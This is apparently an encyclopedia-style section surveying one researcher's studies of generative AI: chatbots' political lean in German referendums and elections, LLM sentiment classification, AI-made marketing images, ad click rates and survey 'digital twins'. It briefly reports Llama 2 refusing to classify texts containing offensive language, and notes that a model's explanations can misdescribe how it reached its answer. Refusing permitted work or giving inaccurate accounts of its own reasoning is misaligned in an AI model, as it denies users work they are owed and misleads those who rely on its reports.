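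Another possible explanation is that the models learned many of the referendum results from their training data. GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority vote in 47 of the 48 referendums. If the centrist parties were usually on the winning side, a model that reproduced the results would look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the voters for referendums held after a model's release, but there were few of these.

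The original concern was what happens when a voter asks for advice, and none of this shows that. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested it with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*. For each of 6,022 Germans who had voted in 2025, they gave the model the person's views on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to that person, and asked it to recommend a party. For comparison, they used experts' ratings of the parties to calculate which one was closest to each voter.

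Gemini recommended the same party as this calculation for just under 70 percent of the voters. It recommended the AfD more often than the calculation did (29 percent of voters against 19 percent) and Die Linke less often (2 percent against 5 percent), so the differences did not favor the left. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to voters whom the calculation had matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP.

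Atkinson and Saproza could not establish the cause. Gemini's training data may have contained more text about the AfD, or Gemini may have placed the CDU/CSU closer to the centre on immigration than the experts did. The test also covered only three issues, far fewer than the Wahl-O-Mat's 38. Still, a model's own answers to a questionnaire seem to be a poor guide to the advice it gives someone who has stated their views.

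## Generative AI research and public statements, 2023 to 2026

Hartmann's earlier papers had measured what people write and photograph, but from 2023 on he increasingly studied what models produce and how well they imitate people. In December 2022, he and his co-authors put political statements to ChatGPT, and he was also testing whether people would click on computer-generated advertisements. *The power of generative marketing* (Hartmann, Exner and Domdey, 2025) mentions this field test in a footnote. The test compared images from 13 models with a stock photo, and the best of them had a click rate more than 20 percent higher than the photo's.

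In *Generative AI*, Feuerriegel, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) distinguish discriminative models, which learn a boundary between categories such as positive and negative reviews, from generative models, which learn how the data are distributed and can therefore also produce new examples. Some older methods are also generative in this sense. Naive Bayes, one of the winners of the 2019 comparison, estimates how often each word occurs in each category. It could produce a "positive review" by drawing words at those rates, but they would be in a jumbled order.

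### Chat models as sentiment classifiers

In a 2024 study, Krugmann and Hartmann tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 could classify texts as positive or negative without labelled examples. Across 3,120 texts from 16 datasets, GPT-4 classified 93.1 percent correctly, Llama 2 90.9 percent and GPT-3.5 87.7 percent.

SiEBERT's average was still higher. But on the headphone reviews, the only dataset known to be new to it, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both scored half a percentage point higher, a difference of one review.

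Adding a neutral category made the task harder for every model. GPT-4 averaged 82.6 percent on four datasets, compared with 77.7 percent for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on more than 5,000 social media posts. GPT-4 did much better on iPhone reviews (88.9 percent to 73.2), but fine-tuning still gave RoBERTa a large advantage on a set of tweets similar to its training data (86.4 to 71.2).

The chat models also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-3.5 misclassified 14 percent of the negative texts as positive, while GPT-4 had a slight bias toward negative. Llama 2 sometimes refused to classify a text because of offensive language, and it missed the sarcasm when a stranded airline passenger claimed to love the two extra days. Adding six worked examples to the prompt improved GPT-4's results on seven of eight datasets but worsened Llama 2's on all eight. All three models are now several generations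 old, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

Krugmann and Hartmann also had 15 marketing academics rate how understandable, detailed and trustworthy the models' explanations of their classifications seemed. Llama 2's explanations were rated highest, closely followed by GPT-4's. An explanation could be rated highly and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

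### Generated marketing images

*The power of generative marketing* examines whether AI can create "superhuman" marketing images. Hartmann wrote it with Yannick Exner, a doctoral student at his professorship, and Samuel Domdey of the Technical University of Berlin. In three studies, they tested seven image models from late 2023 and early 2024.

In the first, a program wrote descriptions of 2,400 human-made pictures, and seven models used them to make 10,320 new pictures. Ten people rated each picture for quality and realism on seven-point scales. Four of the models scored higher than the human-made pictures on quality, but the largest advantage, for Adobe's Firefly 2, was only 0.16 points. Only Realistic Vision scored higher on realism, by 0.07 points, while OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored half a point lower than the human-made pictures. All seven models scored higher on aesthetics, which was rated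 by an algorithm rather than by people.

These results support calling the AI images "about as good as human-made" better than calling them "superhuman". TUM School of Management's *The Power of Generative AI in Visual Marketing* (2024) overstates the results by reporting that the AI images "consistently scored higher" on quality and realism, although six of the seven models scored lower on realism.

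For the second study, the authors gave the models and three freelancers the same four briefings for Red Bull pictures, then showed each of 1,575 people one of the 32 resulting images. DALL-E 3 beat the freelancers significantly on five of ten measures, including creativity and how well the image matched the briefing. No model significantly raised people's intention to buy the drink.

This comparison used only four human-made pictures, which cost $100 each. One freelancer designed a can for a lime flavour instead of mint, and another delivered an illustration instead of a photograph. A client would normally have sent these back, but the authors allowed no revisions for people or models. The cost advantage is much clearer, since a DALL-E 3 image cost four cents.

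The third study used a real advertising campaign on Meta's platform for a company that sells marketing courses. The company's chief executive chose a stock photo of two hands holding puzzle pieces at sunset, and each model made a version of it. Hartmann and colleagues recorded 907 clicks from 173,022 impressions. DALL-E 3's version had a click-through rate of 0.80 percent, compared with 0.53 percent for the stock photo. The other six versions ranged from 0.40 to 0.54 percent.

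The gap between DALL-E 3 and the photo is too large to attribute to chance, even after accounting for the seven comparisons. But each model contributed only one picture, so the test can't show how much of the gap is due to the model and how much to the particular picture. The authors suggest that DALL-E 3's picture worked better because viewers could imagine holding the pieces themselves, whereas the stock photo included a second person. They proposed the same mechanism for brand selfies. If they are right, a human photographer could have gained the same advantage by leaving out the second person.

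### Advertisements that do not look like AI

A better test needs many pictures by many advertisers. For *AI in disguise* (2025), Exner and Hartmann worked with Netzer, of Columbia Business School, and Shunyuan Zhang, of Harvard Business School. They obtained data from the advertising company Taboola, which had released a free ad-generating tool in July 2023. The full data covered more than 16 billion ad showings.

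Advertisers who use such a tool may differ from those who don't, so the authors looked for natural experiments. They compared ads that the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. This left 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers. AI-generated images had a higher raw click rate (0.76 percent against 0.65 percent), but the difference disappeared when the authors compared ads within the same campaign.

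They then asked five people to judge whether each image looked human-made or AI-generated, and converted the answers into a score *a* from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-generated). According to their regression model, using an AI-generated image multiplies the odds of a click by

e^(0.287 − 0.518a)

compared with a human-made image that has the same score. At a = 0 the factor is 1.33, a third more clicks. It falls to 1 at a score of about 0.55 and to 0.79 at a = 1. People were poor judges of where an image came from, and they took about a quarter of the human-made images for AI. Strong colours made them suspect AI, correctly. Large faces made them think of human work, although the AI-generated images tended to have larger faces.

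An image that "looks like AI" may put people off for some other reason, such as garbled lettering, because the study did not randomly assign which images looked artificial. The authors controlled for many visual features, but could not control for all of them. The tool offered several images to choose from, so the study compares human-made images with AI-generated ones that a person had already approved. For campaigns aimed at sales, the authors found no significant difference in how many clicks led to a purchase.

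Taboola's tool used Stable Diffusion 2, a model from 2022. The authors revised the paper in December 2025, and MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* reports that the new version includes a small test of image models from 2024 and 2025. The newer models' images were more convincing, but people still recognised some as artificial.

Newer studies by other researchers have produced conflicting results on whether AI-generated ads work better than human-made ones. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, in which Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura used a system that learned from live tests which generated images performed well. In *Research: AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones*, based on 3,000 American consumers, Peruta (2026) found a disadvantage even when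 people could not tell the ads apart, so recognizing an ad as AI-generated is probably not the only cause. The two results may be compatible, because a system that keeps testing images and discarding the weak ones should outperform a typical AI-generated ad.

### Digital twins of survey respondents

In market research, a digital twin is an LLM given one person's data and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Companies hope to use twins to test ideas without surveying real customers each time. Researchers have mostly built them from interviews or surveys designed for the purpose. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) instead used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They chose it because it resembles the mixed data companies already hold about customers.

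They drew 500 people at random from 16,055 respondents to the 2023 survey and set aside 183 questions for the test. The other 766 questions were available for building the twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann built each person's twin in 60 ways, by combining

- three open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3), because the survey's licence ruled out closed models,
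- five amounts of information, from 38 demographic questions alone to those plus a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the 728 others,
- two formats, a written summary of the person or the original questions and answers laid out as a chat,
- and two modes, with or without reasoning before the answer.

They added the most informative questions first. Their measure was normalised entropy,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k

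where k is the number of possible answers and each p is the share of people who gave that answer. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 if people split evenly, but only about 0.08 if 99 percent say yes. In the end the order made no detectable difference, and the same number of randomly chosen questions worked just as well.

For questions with ordered answers, the accuracy score is

1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / (number of options − 1)

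If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.833. Questions about amounts are scored similarly, with the difference divided by the range of possible values. For unordered categories, a twin gets 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other.

This scoring method is generous. If people's answers are spread evenly over a seven-point scale, a program that always answers 4 is off by 12/7 ≈ 1.7 points on average but still scores about 71 percent. It scores even higher if most people choose the middle of the scale. The study's best accuracy, 78.8 percent, therefore means little unless we know what a model would score with no personal information.

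Kinzinger and Hartmann measured this baseline for Qwen 3, using the chat format without reasoning. The model scored 65 to 66 percent with the personal information left blank. Including the demographic questions raised the score to 70.6 percent, and including all 766 questions raised it to 76.2 percent, about 11 percentage points above the baseline.

The second measure is harder to inflate. For each question with ordered or numerical answers, the authors calculated the correlation between the twins' and the real people's answers, then averaged the correlations. A program that gives everyone the same answer scores 0. They call this rank-order correlation, although they use the ordinary Pearson formula, which works with the answers themselves rather than their ranks.

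Gemma 4 achieved the best accuracy and Qwen 3 the best correlation, both with the chat format and reasoning:

| Information given | Gemma 4 accuracy | Gemma 4 correlation | Qwen 3 accuracy | Qwen 3 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 74.8% | 0.362 | 71.7% | 0.299 |
| Plus a quarter of the other questions | 70.5% | 0.337 | 70.7% | 0.359 |
| Plus half | 75.5% | 0.454 | 73.5% | 0.468 |
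| Plus three quarters | 77.2% | 0.542 | 75.3% | 0.565 |
| Plus all | 78.8% | 0.502 | 76.7% | 0.590 |

Gemma 4 scored 74.8 percent from demographics alone, and the 728 further questions added only 4 points. The first quarter of those questions made it less accurate. The correlations give a better reason to collect more data, since Qwen 3's almost doubled. At a correlation of 0.590, the twins' answers account for about 35 percent of the variation between people (0.590² ≈ 0.35). The twins could therefore be useful for dividing customers into groups, but they are far from copies of individual customers.

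With all the information included, every model was more accurate with the chat format than with the summary. For example, one respondent had chosen the lowest of six points for getting annoyed when others take her attention away, but the summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed, not how strongly she had answered. However, the chat format needed almost three times as much text. Reasoning improved the correlation for Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 but hardly changed accuracy, and it made Qwen 3 take 21 times as long.

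Kinzinger and Hartmann note that their best accuracy is above the 74.8 percent that Peng and colleagues reported in 2025 for twins of Americans. The two figures are not comparable, because Peng's team asked different questions and its model scored 73.4 percent with no personal information. The gain over a blank persona is a fairer comparison. It was about 11 points for the German twins and 1.4 for the American twins.

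Many of the 183 test questions were about facts of people's lives. Migration and integration made up 22 percent, housing and household 16 percent, and employment 15 percent. Only seven questions dealt with attitudes, values and personality. Kinzinger and Hartmann split the questions at random, so a twin could often predict a fact about someone's job or home from a related answer. Predicting the same person's opinion of a new product is probably harder.

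The authors acknowledge that their general-population survey did not ask about brands and purchases, as consumer research would, and that they could not test the strongest closed models. They still conclude that any firm with a varied panel of customer responses can build twins, which goes beyond their evidence. They also did not test whether a model's own political leanings distort its twins' answers. This matters for any company or pollster that wants to ask twins about politics, because Hartmann and others had measured a political lean in chatbots.

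### Public statements and reception

The ChatGPT paper brought Hartmann attention beyond marketing. *Artificial intelligence has an opinion*, an August 2023 profile from the TUM School of Management, mentions coverage in the *Boston Globe*, the German business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. It also says that a background paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, cited the study. In the United States, Brookings' *The politics of AI* used the study to introduce the problem of political bias in chatbots.

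Like the paper, the profile leaves open where the bias comes from, but it adds the developers' outlook to the possible sources. It also leaves open the effect on users. Hartmann said that making the models "safe and unbiased is a nontrivial problem", and he was pleased that the project had started a discussion among researchers and the public.

Hartmann was more optimistic about competition. According to the profile, he welcomed the growing variety of open-source models because users would be able to choose one they trust and the risk of political bias would fall. This works only if the models differ, and later studies found a similar political lean in models from several companies. If the models come to differ, people may pick the one that agrees with them, so having more choice would not necessarily give each user a more balanced chatbot.

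Hartmann also saw "a lot of potential in the collaboration between humans and machines". He described a process in which a person comes up with ideas, develops a draft with ChatGPT and improves it in a dialogue. His own experiments provide little evidence about such collaboration, since they mostly compared AI with people. The Taboola study comes closest to examining it, because advertisers chose which generated images to use.

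### Balanced or openly partisan chatbots

In the same profile, Hartmann wondered whether developers would build models that offer several perspectives on controversial issues, or whether chatbots would lean in different directions, as news outlets do. Companies were already trying both approaches. According to AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, OpenAI said in February 2023 that the workers who fine-tune ChatGPT train it to refuse to give opinions on controversial political questions. Elon Musk, by contrast, built Grok as an alternative after complaining that ChatGPT was "woke", according to *How Chatbots became Political*, a university course page.

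Refusing to take sides differs from offering several perspectives, and a chatbot can also show bias in how it presents an issue. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discussed contentious topics. Many models could take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and more users trusted the neutral answers, which gives developers a commercial reason to aim for balance.

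The partisan alternative has been slower to show up in the measurements, since even Grok-3-mini agreed least with the AfD on the Wahl-O-Mat.
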